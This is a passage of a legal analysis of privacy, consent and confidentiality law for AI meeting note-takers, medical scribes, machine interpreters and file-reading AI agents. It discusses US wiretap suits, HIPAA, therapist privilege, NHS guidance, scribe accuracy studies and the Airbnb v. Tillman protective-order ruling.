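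Otter replied that it was only providing a service to the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not suffered the concrete injury a federal court requires. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee rejected both arguments at this stage and let the main claims under the federal Wiretap Act, the California act and the Illinois law continue. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she considered the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without consent a plausible injury.

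Lee dismissed the computer-access claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. According to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026), several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. That part of the ruling is a warning that joining a meeting doesn't automatically make everything in it private.

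The ruling only allows the case to proceed. Lee had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, and Otter can still try to prove that participants knew about the bot and agreed to it. The ruling may also have little bearing on providers that promise not to train on conversations. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Lee relied on allegations that Otter had actually used the data to develop its models and services. Those allegations would probably make Otter a separate listener under either test.

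### Granola and Gemini

Unlike Otter, Granola adds no bot that other participants could see in the meeting, and the plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the same court in July 2026, is suing over that. According to Bleicher and Landis, the plaintiff cites Granola's advertising, which said other participants wouldn't know the software was there, and argues that people can't consent to something they don't know about. Granola offers notices, but the user has to turn them on.

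To win the federal claim, the plaintiff must overcome the user's own consent. She argues that the crime-or-tort exception applies because Granola violated California's wiretap act and other laws. This argument is weak if the only wrong is the secret recording itself. Accepting it would make one-party consent under federal law mean little in any state that requires everyone's consent, because any recording that broke the state rule would also break the federal one. Her argument is stronger if she can show that Granola recorded people in order to do something separately unlawful with their words. Bleicher and Landis, writing in late October, mention no ruling on these points.

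In *Thele v. Google*, two users alleged that Google had turned on its Gemini AI by default in their existing Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts, allowing it to track their private communications. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 and gave them 21 days to amend, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The users had described what Gemini could read without identifying any of their own communications that it had read. They also couldn't get an injunction, because they could turn the feature off. They have since filed an amended complaint.

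Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in privacy suits, draws the broad lesson that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. This holds for standing in federal court, but it doesn't refute the capability test, which decides whether a company that received someone's words counts as a third party. The users in *Thele* had not shown that Gemini received any of their words. A person whose meeting Otter transcribed can point to the transcript as evidence, and if she had no Otter account, she had no setting to turn off.

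### What counts as notice?

A bot's name in the participant list shows anyone who looks that software is present, but not what the provider will do with the recording. Brewer's complaint focuses on this gap, alleging that he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself, as opposed to the account holder, would keep his words. *Javier* supports the distinction. Breyer thought that a visitor to the insurance website might have agreed to let the insurer collect his answers without agreeing to let its software vendor do so. Still, someone who sees "Otter Notetaker" in the list and keeps talking has a weak argument that he didn't agree to transcription, though his objection to training is much stronger.

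A banner is harder to miss, but it doesn't help someone who has dialled in by phone. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* notes that the form and timing of these notices vary between platforms. Timing matters because consent may not cover recording that has already happened. In an earlier appeal in *Javier*, the Ninth Circuit held that accepting a privacy policy at the end of a web form did not establish consent to the recording that came before. A negotiator who sees the banner only after making an offer could make the same argument about the recording of that offer.

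In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a customer who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". She argues that the notice didn't mention that an AI company was receiving her words for its own use. Bleicher and Landis think she sued in a California state court, without a federal claim, partly because standing rules can be less strict there. Her argument is reasonable, since most callers would assume that the restaurant was recording them. But if a court accepts it, many businesses will have to rewrite a warning they have used for years.

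A clause in the calendar invitation comes early enough, but participants may not see it, because people forward invitations and assistants accept them for their bosses. Implied consent depends on knowing agreement, so a participant who read the clause and joined anyway has probably consented, while one who never saw it probably hasn't. A clause in the provider's privacy policy gives even worse notice. The plaintiffs say a reader had to combine two separate passages to learn that Otter kept conversations indefinitely.

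The safest way to give notice is to announce the recording aloud before the discussion starts. Someone can name the software and its provider, say whether the provider may train on the conversation, and wait for objections. People do sometimes object. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that corporate lawyers have begun ejecting note-taking bots before meetings start.

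Widespread use of AI note-takers could weaken the law's protection. If transcription becomes the default at work, as Granola's chief executive expects, people will find it harder to claim under section 632 that they reasonably expected not to be recorded. Breyer also left open whether a service could become so common that people should expect it. This reasoning should carry less weight in a closed negotiation, especially if the parties have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids recording.

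### Voiceprints

Illinois' voiceprint law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires more than an announcement. A company must give written notice, get a written release, and publish a policy on how long it keeps voiceprints. Law360's *Pierson Walker et al v. Otter.ai, Inc.* (2025) describes a suit alleging that Otter had neither consent nor a published policy. Fireflies faces similar claims in federal court in Illinois, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*.

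A voice recording is not necessarily a voiceprint. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that in June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss an Illinois woman's claims against Meta because the parties still disputed whether it had obtained her recordings in a way capable of identifying her. Software that separates "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" during one meeting may therefore carry less legal risk than software that recognises the same person at a later meeting.

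Meta defeated another voiceprint suit because the user had agreed to its use of his data when he signed up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. A note-taking company can't easily use this defence against people who never opened an account, and it is also least likely to have asked them for a written release.

### The absent-minded participant in Europe

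Suppose a participant misses the recording banner because he is checking his email. An American judge might infer that he consented, since he was warned and stayed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), he has not consented, because consent requires a clear affirmative act, and silence or inactivity is not enough.

But the recording may still be lawful. An organisation can process personal data without consent if it has another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. It must then tell them what it is doing and respect their right to object. An employer might justify transcribing a routine meeting on this basis, but would find secret transcription harder to justify. Using a voiceprint to identify someone usually requires explicit consent.

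The GDPR also distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process data, and a processor, which acts on a controller's instructions. The law firm Michalsons argues that a note-taking company is a controller and can't pass its responsibilities to the host. This is right when the company trains models for its own purposes, but a provider that only follows its customer's instructions is normally a processor. The distinction resembles the American argument over extensions and separate listeners, but it is closer to *Graham* than to the capability test because it depends on what the provider decides to do with the data.

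National criminal law can be stricter than the GDPR. Germany, for instance, makes it an offence to record someone's non-public speech without authorisation, even if the person recording takes part in the conversation.

### A negotiation in four places

The next round of the gas talks takes place by video. The company's negotiator and his aide are in Houston, the ministry's outside counsel is in San Francisco, its geologist is in Chicago and the deputy minister is in Berlin. The aide transcribes the call on her laptop without telling anyone.

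Federal and Texas law both accept the aide's consent alone, unless she has a criminal or tortious purpose. California law probably still protects the ministry's counsel. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to a firm that had recorded calls with Californian clients from Georgia, where one party's consent was enough. The court refused to award damages for the past recordings, partly because the firm might have relied on Georgia law, but companies have had notice of the rule since then. If the call was confidential, the aide probably violated section 632. The note-taker's provider may also have violated section 631, depending on the test the court applies and what the provider may do with the transcript.

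Illinois has its own all-party consent rule for secretly recording private conversations. If the software also makes a voiceprint of the geologist, she could sue the provider under the state's biometric law, although the provider might argue that it processed the voice data outside Illinois. In Berlin, German criminal law is a more obvious concern than the GDPR, which may not apply to a Houston company that has no European office and doesn't sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

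The ministry's live-translation app is not clearly safer. The aide using it is a participant, so his consent is enough under federal law. If the app saves nothing, he may not have "recorded" the call under section 632. But the provider learns what people are saying while they say it, and consumer terms may let it use their words. If they do, the provider could be an eavesdropper under section 631 by the capability test, and the aide could be liable for helping it.

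The delegations can avoid most of these problems by following the strictest rule: asking everyone for consent at the start, and getting a written release if the software makes voiceprints. The company's aide may not want to ask, because the ministry could refuse. But a secret transcript might not help the company much in a later lawsuit, since California generally bars illegally made recordings from evidence in civil cases.

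## Medical conversations: AI scribes, machine interpreters and patient secrecy

Doctors have to share what patients tell them with laboratories, insurers, billing firms and typing services, so US health-privacy law lets an outside company handle patients' information once it has signed a suitable contract. Under such a contract, the maker of an ambient scribe, an AI note-taker that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, can receive every word without the doctor breaching confidentiality. But the contract doesn't determine whether the recording was legal or whether a court can order someone to produce it.

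### What the HIPAA contract covers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its regulations bind most US doctors, hospitals and health insurers. A company that handles identifiable patient information on their behalf is a "business associate". A hospital that gives such information to an AI scribe vendor without a business-associate contract violates HIPAA even if nothing leaks.

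The contract must state what the company may do with the information and, with narrow exceptions, can't permit anything the hospital couldn't do. The company must promise to safeguard the information, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, help the hospital answer patients' requests to see or correct their records, and make its books available to federal regulators. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the information if that is feasible. Regulators can also penalise the company directly. The company therefore owes a duty of secrecy and faces sanctions for breaking it, so its position is much closer to a professional interpreter's than a consumer translation app's is.

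The contract doesn't have to mention the patient's agreement, because HIPAA lets a hospital use and share information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient. The paperwork can therefore be in order even if the patient has never heard of the company. HIPAA also sets no maximum time for keeping audio. The contract may let the company strip out identifying details and use what remains for its own products, because HIPAA doesn't protect properly de-identified data. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so those who object to a scribe have to rely on other laws. If a patient records the visit with her own note-taking app, HIPAA normally doesn't bind the app's provider.

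### Doctor-patient and psychotherapist privilege

HIPAA allows a hospital to hand over records under a court order, and in some circumstances under a subpoena, so a patient who wants to stop it needs a privilege. Most US states have a doctor-patient privilege, usually with an exception for patients who sue over the condition. Federal law has no general doctor-patient privilege, although federal courts apply state privileges in civil cases that state law governs. The same scribe transcript might therefore be privileged in a state contract dispute but available to a federal grand jury.

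Psychotherapy is different. Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed a man in 1991, and his family sued her. After the shooting, Redmond had about 50 sessions with Karen Beyer, a clinical social worker, and the family demanded Beyer's notes. Redmond and Beyer refused, and the trial judge told the jury it could presume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded the family $545,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996).

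The Court held that federal law protects confidential communications between a patient and a licensed psychotherapist, including a social worker, in the course of diagnosis or treatment. It reasoned that therapy depends on the patient's willingness to talk about shameful things, while a physical examination can often succeed without much trust. It also refused to let judges weigh each patient's privacy against the need for evidence, because a patient can't rely on a promise of secrecy that a judge may later withdraw. But it suggested that the privilege might have to give way if a therapist could prevent serious harm only by disclosing what a patient said.

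### A scribe in the therapy room

*Jaffee* protected Beyer's notes as well as the conversations. A transcript that software makes for a therapist serves the same purpose as those notes, so it should start out privileged too. The Court did not discuss third parties who assist the therapist, but California's psychotherapist privilege expressly covers disclosure to people who are reasonably necessary to the purpose of the consultation. As with a lawyer's note-taker, a software company that only drafts the note fits that description more easily than one that also trains its models on the sessions.

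Even then, the privilege belongs to the patient, and she has not decided to give it up just because a clinic chose a badly drafted contract or recorded her without telling her. If a court found waiver in those circumstances, it would be punishing her for the clinic's conduct, and under *Jaffee*'s reasoning, other patients would have reason to say less.

HIPAA's extra protection for therapy is easier to lose. A hospital normally needs written authorisation to disclose a therapist's notes on the contents of a session ("psychotherapy notes"), but only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record. If an AI scribe files its summary in the main chart, the summary is an ordinary record, however intimate its contents. Many more employees can then open it, though *Jaffee* may still keep it out of court.

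Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, announced in 2024 that it was introducing a scribe called Abridge, and some of its therapists now use it. They must ask patients first. But several therapists told The Markup, for *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), that the consent process doesn't cover how long the recordings are kept, where they go or who can listen to them, and that Kaiser hasn't told therapists either. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker and union steward who declined to use the tool, said managers often recommend it to colleagues who face discipline over late notes. Kaiser's medical group says that it vetted the technology carefully and that doctors and patients like it. Marcucci-Morris isn't neutral, since she also bargains with Kaiser for the union. Still, Kaiser could answer much of her complaint by publishing the retention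 period and the list of people with access.

### The Sharp lawsuit

In July 2025 Jose Saucedo saw a doctor at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego. He says he learned from his notes afterwards that Abridge had recorded the visit. In late November 2025 he filed a proposed class action in state court. The lawsuit alleges that the software automatically wrote in charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when nobody had asked them (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

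The complaint alleges that Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025 and estimates that the software may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. It also alleges that the audio went to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review it. According to the suit, the clinic apologised when Saucedo complained and told him the file could stay on the servers for about a month. He wants damages and a court order against using the tool without proper consent. *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that he also wants amended medical records. Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation. The suit cites the $5,000 per violation that California's recording law allows, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. For 100,000 patients that would be $500 million, so Sharp would have a strong reason to settle if a court certified the class.

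Saucedo's claim under the recording law looks stronger than his claim under California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. He argues that the act required written authorisation before Sharp shared his information with an outside company. But the act has an exception for companies that process medical data or provide administrative services to a doctor, and Sharp can argue that it covers a scribe. The exception doesn't excuse recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

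The alleged consent statements could also make it harder to prove consent for patients whose doctors did ask. A hospital accused of secret recording would normally point to the chart to show that the patient agreed, but a consent statement proves nothing if a template adds it after every visit. The audio might show what the doctor said, if it captured the start of the visit, but by the clinic's account it would have been gone within about a month.

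eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the case as still open in April 2026. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, listed it in May among the cases to follow, along with *Stewart v. Kurien*, a California suit with similar allegations. Neither reports a ruling on whether the recording was lawful.

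Christina Washington and two other patients sued other hospitals over the same product in federal court in April (*Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). TechTarget identifies the defendants as the California systems Sutter Health and MemorialCare. eMarketer notes that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission, so the hospitals may find it hard to blame the software if their staff did not use it. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a class action in November accused healthcare providers of breaking Pennsylvania's wiretap law.

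A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, also reported in November 2026, focuses more on what the provider did with the recordings. A parent alleges that Abridge used children's consultations to improve its products and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent, according to Van Alstin in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its tools comply with HIPAA. Even if they do, that may not answer the claim, because compliance doesn't show that parents knew about the recording or agreed to the use.

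Federal wiretap claims may be harder to win. Farley and Saladrigas describe *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which an Illinois federal judge in January 2026 dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics. The judge held that an exception applied because the telephone company was intercepting the calls in the ordinary course of providing an AI-powered phone service. That exception is for companies that carry communications, so it doesn't obviously apply to a scribe that listens to two people in the same room.

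### Who can have the recording?

Patients sometimes want the audio preserved. At the end of a telehealth visit in 2026, a doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington state told Gail Raphael that she would no longer treat her. Raphael asked for the scribe's recording, and the clinic refused. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a trial judge ruled on 7 August that the recording was exempt from the state law that gives patients access to their records, because it served the "administrative purpose" of helping the doctor write the note.

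*Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* is a report on the Henry ruling by the American Medical Association (AMA), which had filed a brief supporting the clinic. It compares the audio to dictation or a doctor's rough notes. The comparison fits the audio's purpose better than its content, because a scribe's recording also contains the patient's words and may be the only reliable evidence of what each person said. The AMA also wants such material kept from opponents in litigation. As reported, the ruling concerned a patient's records request, so a patient who sues for malpractice can still argue that ordinary discovery rules entitle her to the audio if it exists.

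English patients have a clearer right. NHS England, which runs the health service there, issued its first guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025, as HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported. It mainly covered buying and deploying the tools safely. NHS England published fuller rules on patient information in spring 2026, with input from the data-protection regulator, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

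NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lets clinicians rely on implied rather than explicit consent when they use a scribe for a patient's own care. They must still tell the patient at the start of the session, because people can't be assumed to expect a new technology. If the patient says no, the clinician can't use it. The guidance anticipates that clinicians may eventually stop announcing the tool to patients who already know about it. It also leaves clinicians to judge whether a conversation is too sensitive to record, and tells organisations to make sure the provider uses patient data only for the patient's care.

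Under the guidance, the organisation could delete the audio and transcript once a clinician has approved the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety. While they exist, the patient can request copies, and a request pauses deletion. In England, Raphael would probably have had a right to her recording if she had asked before the clinic deleted it, which could mean asking the same day.

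The regulator has relaxed its view of the products. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* said that software using generative AI to summarise consultations would probably count as a medical device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the medicines regulator, announced on 29 July that some tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Suppliers certify themselves for the national registry, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete, so catching errors depends heavily on the clinician who reads the draft.

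### Benefits and errors

The best evidence that scribes help comes from randomised trials, and it is stronger on how doctors feel than on how much time they save. The largest trial, by Lukac and colleagues, assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual routine. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, reports that task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, on a scale that runs to 400. Work exhaustion also fell. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own workload, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

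The review's pooled estimate shows a slight saving in documentation time with scribes, but its confidence interval runs from a large saving to a moderate increase. Uncontrolled studies have more impressive results. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of 263 clinicians in six US health systems with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of that drop the scribe caused. In the simulated primary-care visits in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%. The visits did not become significantly shorter, perhaps because doctors spent some of the time checking the draft.

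Human scribes save a similar amount of time. One study cited in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* found that they cut documentation time by 36% in two emergency departments. Hospitals were already allowing an extra listener for this purpose. The software mainly makes one affordable for every doctor and adds a recording.

Errors in the notes are harder to count, because someone has to compare each sentence with what was said. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check almost 13,000 sentences in AI-written notes. The clinicians found that 1.47% had no basis in the consultation transcript, and that the notes wrongly left out 3.45% of the transcript's sentences. They judged that 44% of the invented sentences and 17% of the omissions could affect diagnosis or treatment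 if uncorrected. If inventions occur at random at this rate, a 30-sentence note has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. The researchers worked for a company that makes a scribe. They found that better prompts reduced the errors considerably, so current products may well do better.

That study began with a transcript, which can be wrong. Koenecke and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that a 2023 version of the Whisper speech model added phrases nobody had spoken when transcribing about 1% of their audio clips. This happened more often to people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and causes long pauses. NHS England still warns that accents and speech impairments can reduce accuracy.

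Deleting the audio promptly protects the patient from a leak, but then nobody can check whether a strange sentence in the chart came from her or from the software. A tired doctor is also more likely to catch an invented symptom than a missing one. Keeping the audio for a few days, long enough for the patient to read the note and object, would be a reasonable compromise.

### Do patients say less?

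The trials measured doctors' workload, not what patients left unsaid, and there is little direct evidence on how scribes affect that. Many patients already withhold information. In two US surveys that Levy and colleagues published in 2018, about 60% to 80% of respondents admitted withholding medically relevant information from a clinician, often for fear of judgement. Recording could make patients withhold more, particularly about drug use, abuse or immigration status. It could also help them open up, because a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient, and clinicians in the six-system study reported giving patients more attention.

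Researchers could test whether recording changes what patients disclose by randomly assigning visits to be recorded or not, then comparing what patients told the doctor with what they wrote in an anonymous questionnaire. The results might still miss the people most affected, since some would refuse to take part or stay away from the clinic. NHS England asks organisations to monitor whether any groups hesitate to seek care because they object to AI scribes.

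### Machine interpreters and section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in federally funded healthcare. A 2024 rule implementing it requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access, and to offer a qualified interpreter free of charge when that access requires one. Qualified interpreters must have shown that they are fluent in both languages, interpret accurately and impartially, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. Software probably could not meet that definition by itself.

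The 2024 rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine-translated text if the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source is technical. Such review is practical for a discharge leaflet, but in a live conversation, a person able to review each sentence might as well interpret. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the rule, but those parts concerned gender identity. The March 2025 executive order making English the official language did not repeal section 1557, which is a statute.

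Accuracy studies support different rules for different languages. Taira and colleagues (2021) tested emergency-department discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into seven languages, and found that it kept the overall meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. Brewster and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT and Google Translate came close to professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but did worse in Haitian Creole. Both studies tested written text and older models. Today's systems are much better, but a doctor can't assume that a product that works well in Spanish is also safe in a language with little written training data.

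Human interpreters make mistakes too. In 57 Spanish-language visits to children's emergency departments, Flores and colleagues (2012) found that 12% of professional interpreters' errors could have had clinical consequences, compared with 22% of errors by untrained helpers such as relatives. For professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the figure was 2%. The standard that software has to beat therefore depends on who else is available to interpret.

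### A rare language at night

In this invented case, a woman arrives at a US emergency department at three in the morning with severe abdominal pain. She speaks Mam, a Mayan language of Guatemala, and very little Spanish. The hospital's telephone service has no Mam interpreter until eight. Her husband speaks Mam and some English. The hospital also has a translation app that lists Mam, and its HIPAA contract forbids the app's provider to train on conversations.

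In an emergency that threatens a patient's safety, the 2024 rule lets an accompanying adult, such as her husband, interpret temporarily while the hospital looks for a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm or add to what was said. The rule makes no similar exception for an app. But using her husband puts her secrets at risk. The doctor needs to ask whether she could be pregnant, whether she has had an abortion and whether anyone has hit her, and her husband may be the person she most wants to hide the answers from. He owes her no professional duty of confidentiality, and he can change what she says without the doctor knowing.

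The app has no stake in her marriage, and its provider is bound by contract. But the translation may be inaccurate, and nobody on the ward can tell. NHS England advises that someone who understands the language may need to check a translated consultation, but no such person is available until eight.

The doctor should probably use both the husband and the app. The husband can help with allergies, medicines and when the pain began, if the patient seems willing. A nurse can then take him to fill in forms while the doctor uses the app to ask the private questions, in short sentences that she can answer by nodding or shaking her head. The doctor can ask the important ones twice in different words, and a pregnancy test doesn't depend on translation. If the answers make no sense, the doctor should stop relying on the app. Urgent treatment goes ahead under the ordinary emergency rules, and everything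 else should wait for the interpreter.

The hospital should also keep the app's audio until morning, even if it normally deletes each sentence immediately. The Mam interpreter can then listen to the private questions without the husband present and correct the chart. After that, the hospital can delete the audio unless the patient has asked for a copy or the law requires keeping it. If the nurse had used a free app on her own phone, the patient's answers about pregnancy and violence would have gone to a company with no HIPAA contract, and the hospital might have had no way to get them back.

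## AI agents with access to confidential material

A scribe or note-taker picks up what people say within range of its microphone. An AI agent can also open files that nobody has mentioned, combine them with other material and send the result to someone. If a lawyer asks one to draft a letter about a contract, it may read the whole case folder first. Confidentiality rules mostly forbid people to "disclose" or "submit" a document. Those verbs describe a person choosing a document and handing it over, but someone who uses an agent often chooses only the folder.

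### When access becomes disclosure

Suppose the company's aide in the gas talks lets an agent on her laptop use a folder that includes a confidential seabed survey from the ministry. She might have disclosed the survey when she gave that permission, when the agent opened the file, or when a copy of the text left the laptop. If she never asks for anything that involves the survey, the agent may never open it. If the agent does open it, a copy of some or all of the text will usually go to the provider immediately, because most desktop agents rely on a model that runs on the provider's servers. If the model runs on the laptop itself, the agent could read the whole folder without sending anything out.

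Whether a rule should apply when an agent gets permission to open confidential files or only when it opens them depends on the rule's purpose. A client loses privilege by letting an outsider have a confidential communication, so a permission that the agent never used shouldn't count as waiver. A protective order, which limits what a party may do with an opponent's confidential documents, exists to prevent leaks. The permission matters most there because it is often the last decision a person makes before software starts choosing which files to open. Courts already treat human readers in much the same way. The model order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* requires lawyers to keep a record of everyone who has "reviewed or been given access to" confidential documents.

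However, people could break a rule based on access alone without being careless. If a new laptop comes with an AI assistant that can search the whole disk, a litigant might break the rule just by saving a document. A judge could avoid this by asking whether the user knowingly opened the files to the tool. Techdirt reports that the federal appeals court for the western states took a similar approach to hacking in August 2026, ruling that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under federal law.

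### Airbnb v. Tillman

In *Airbnb, Inc. v. Tillman*, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas had to decide what "submit" means when a party uses an AI agent. Alan Tillman is defending himself without a lawyer in the trademark case. In March 2026, the two sides adopted a stricter version of the optional AI paragraph in the Kansas court's model protective order. The model paragraph requires a party that submits confidential information to an AI tool to ensure that it can delete the information when the case ends, that nobody unauthorised can see the information or the tool's results, and that the tool runs in a secure environment. The parties' version required anyone who "intends to submit" such material to "first certify in writing" each safeguard to the other side, according to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*.

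Airbnb then handed over marketing data, settlement agreements, enforcement letters and an expert's report. In April it emailed Tillman to remind him of the procedures he had to follow before "uploading" its documents to an AI tool, and he promised to comply. At his deposition in July he said ChatGPT had helped him draft "pretty much every document" in the case. But he insisted that "nothing has been uploaded", on the grounds that Airbnb's files were on his own hard drive. When Airbnb's lawyers pressed him, he acknowledged AI had examined the expert's report.

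In August he explained that he kept all the case materials in one folder, including every file that Airbnb had marked confidential. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had permission to use that folder when it worked on the litigation, and ran through a business-level ChatGPT account. He had not certified anything beforehand.

In September, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland told Tillman that she could not "under any read of the English language" accept that he had not submitted the documents. Her order of 2 December confirmed that he had violated the protective order. He had asked her to rewrite the clause so that a program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a file would count as submission even if the file stayed local, presumably because he thought access alone would then not count. She found the change unnecessary and noted that it would not have helped him, because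 Codex had intentionally reviewed Airbnb's documents.

Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using any AI-enabled program to access or review Airbnb's confidential material. He must move the files out of his tools' reach, with deadlines from 9 to 31 December, and pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. But Wieland refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had drafted with it. This seems proportionate, because he can still use AI on his own documents and on the law, and he has no lawyer to do that work for him.

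The finding that Tillman violated the order also seems right, whichever moment counts as disclosure, because Codex had reviewed at least one confidential report and Tillman owed Airbnb the certificates before that review. The ruling is weaker authority for the view that access alone counts as disclosure. Wieland's remark in September supports that view, but when she answered Tillman's proposed wording, she relied on what the program had reviewed. A litigant whose agent had permission to open confidential files but opened none could still try to distinguish the case. Either side may also file objections to the ruling with the district judge.

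Tillman told Airbnb that he could erase his folder and the outputs on his own machine, but that he could not "independently certify" what happened to copies in the provider's storage and backups. Almost any customer of an online AI service, including a large law firm, would have to say the same. If "can delete" means deletion that the customer has verified, the clause rules out nearly every tool that doesn't run locally. A more workable clause would require a contract in which the provider promises to delete the material by a stated date. A court can still override such a promise, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

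### What protective orders say about AI

Federal courts began writing AI clauses into protective orders only recently. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, counts at least five district courts that issued or analysed such clauses between 2025 and early 2026, and argues that lawyers should now include one as standard practice. However, eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026) reports that in *Litton v. Roblox*, a group of 28 related cases in California, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang refused in May 2026 to add AI terms to the court's model order because his own standing order already covered the subject.

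Most of the clauses use verbs that leave room for Tillman's argument. The one in *Morgan v. V2X* forbids a party to "input, upload, or submit" confidential information except to a tool with suitable contractual safeguards. A 2025 order from the federal court in western Washington, quoted in Kilpatrick's *Protective Orders in the Age of Generative AI*, forbids anyone to have protected material "loaded into" an AI tool unless everyone who keeps rights to the data has agreed to be bound by the order. Adding "or give an AI tool access to" would remove most of the doubt. The Washington clause has the separate advantage of focusing on who ends up with rights over the data. It allows the use of a provider that keeps no rights, or one that keeps some and agrees to be bound.

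The strictest of these orders came from the same Kansas court, eight months before *Tillman*. People who live within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City are suing its past and present owners over emissions. The protective order already barred both sides from putting confidential documents into AI tools that train on them for general use or can't delete them. The owners wanted the same limits for everything they produced in discovery, including non-confidential documents. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell agreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, dated 25 March 2026. The parties may use "closed" tools, which don't train on the documents for general use and can delete them, but not "open" ones.

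Her best reason is that the recipient of a privileged document can't easily remove it from a model that has trained on it. Companies in large cases hand over huge numbers of documents and sometimes include a privileged one by accident, which the recipient can normally return or destroy. She also thought companies would produce less, or black out more, if they expected opponents to feed everything to a public chatbot. That would hurt the residents too, since they need the documents to prove their case.

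The residents replied that the order let them post the same non-confidential documents on a public website, so a chatbot could hardly do more harm. Mitchell answered that open AI tools could become a central store that makes information public on an unprecedented scale. This is not very convincing, because a website shows anyone the complete document, whereas a model trained on it may never reproduce a line. But the residents had not answered the point about retrieving data or put a figure on the extra cost of closed tools. The owners had no cybersecurity expert either. The ruling is therefore better evidence of how judges will weigh these risks than of their size.

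*Jeffries* and *Tillman* would reach different results on some tools. Mitchell's test depends mainly on what the provider does with the text, so a business account would probably pass if its contract bars training on the text and requires its deletion. Tillman may have had such an account, but he still broke the order that bound him by opening the folder before certifying anything. A party bound by both kinds of clause has to choose a suitable tool and tell the other side before the tool can access the files.

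### Secrets within a conversation

An agent can also reveal a secret to the people it talks to, even when its provider handles the data properly. It can appropriately discuss the company's lowest acceptable price with the company's lawyers, but not with the ministry. Under what researchers call **contextual privacy**, whether it is proper to share a fact depends on who is listening, how they are related to the person concerned, and the norms of the setting. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the idea in 2004 as contextual integrity. It suits professional secrets well because good lawyers and interpreters constantly make such judgements.

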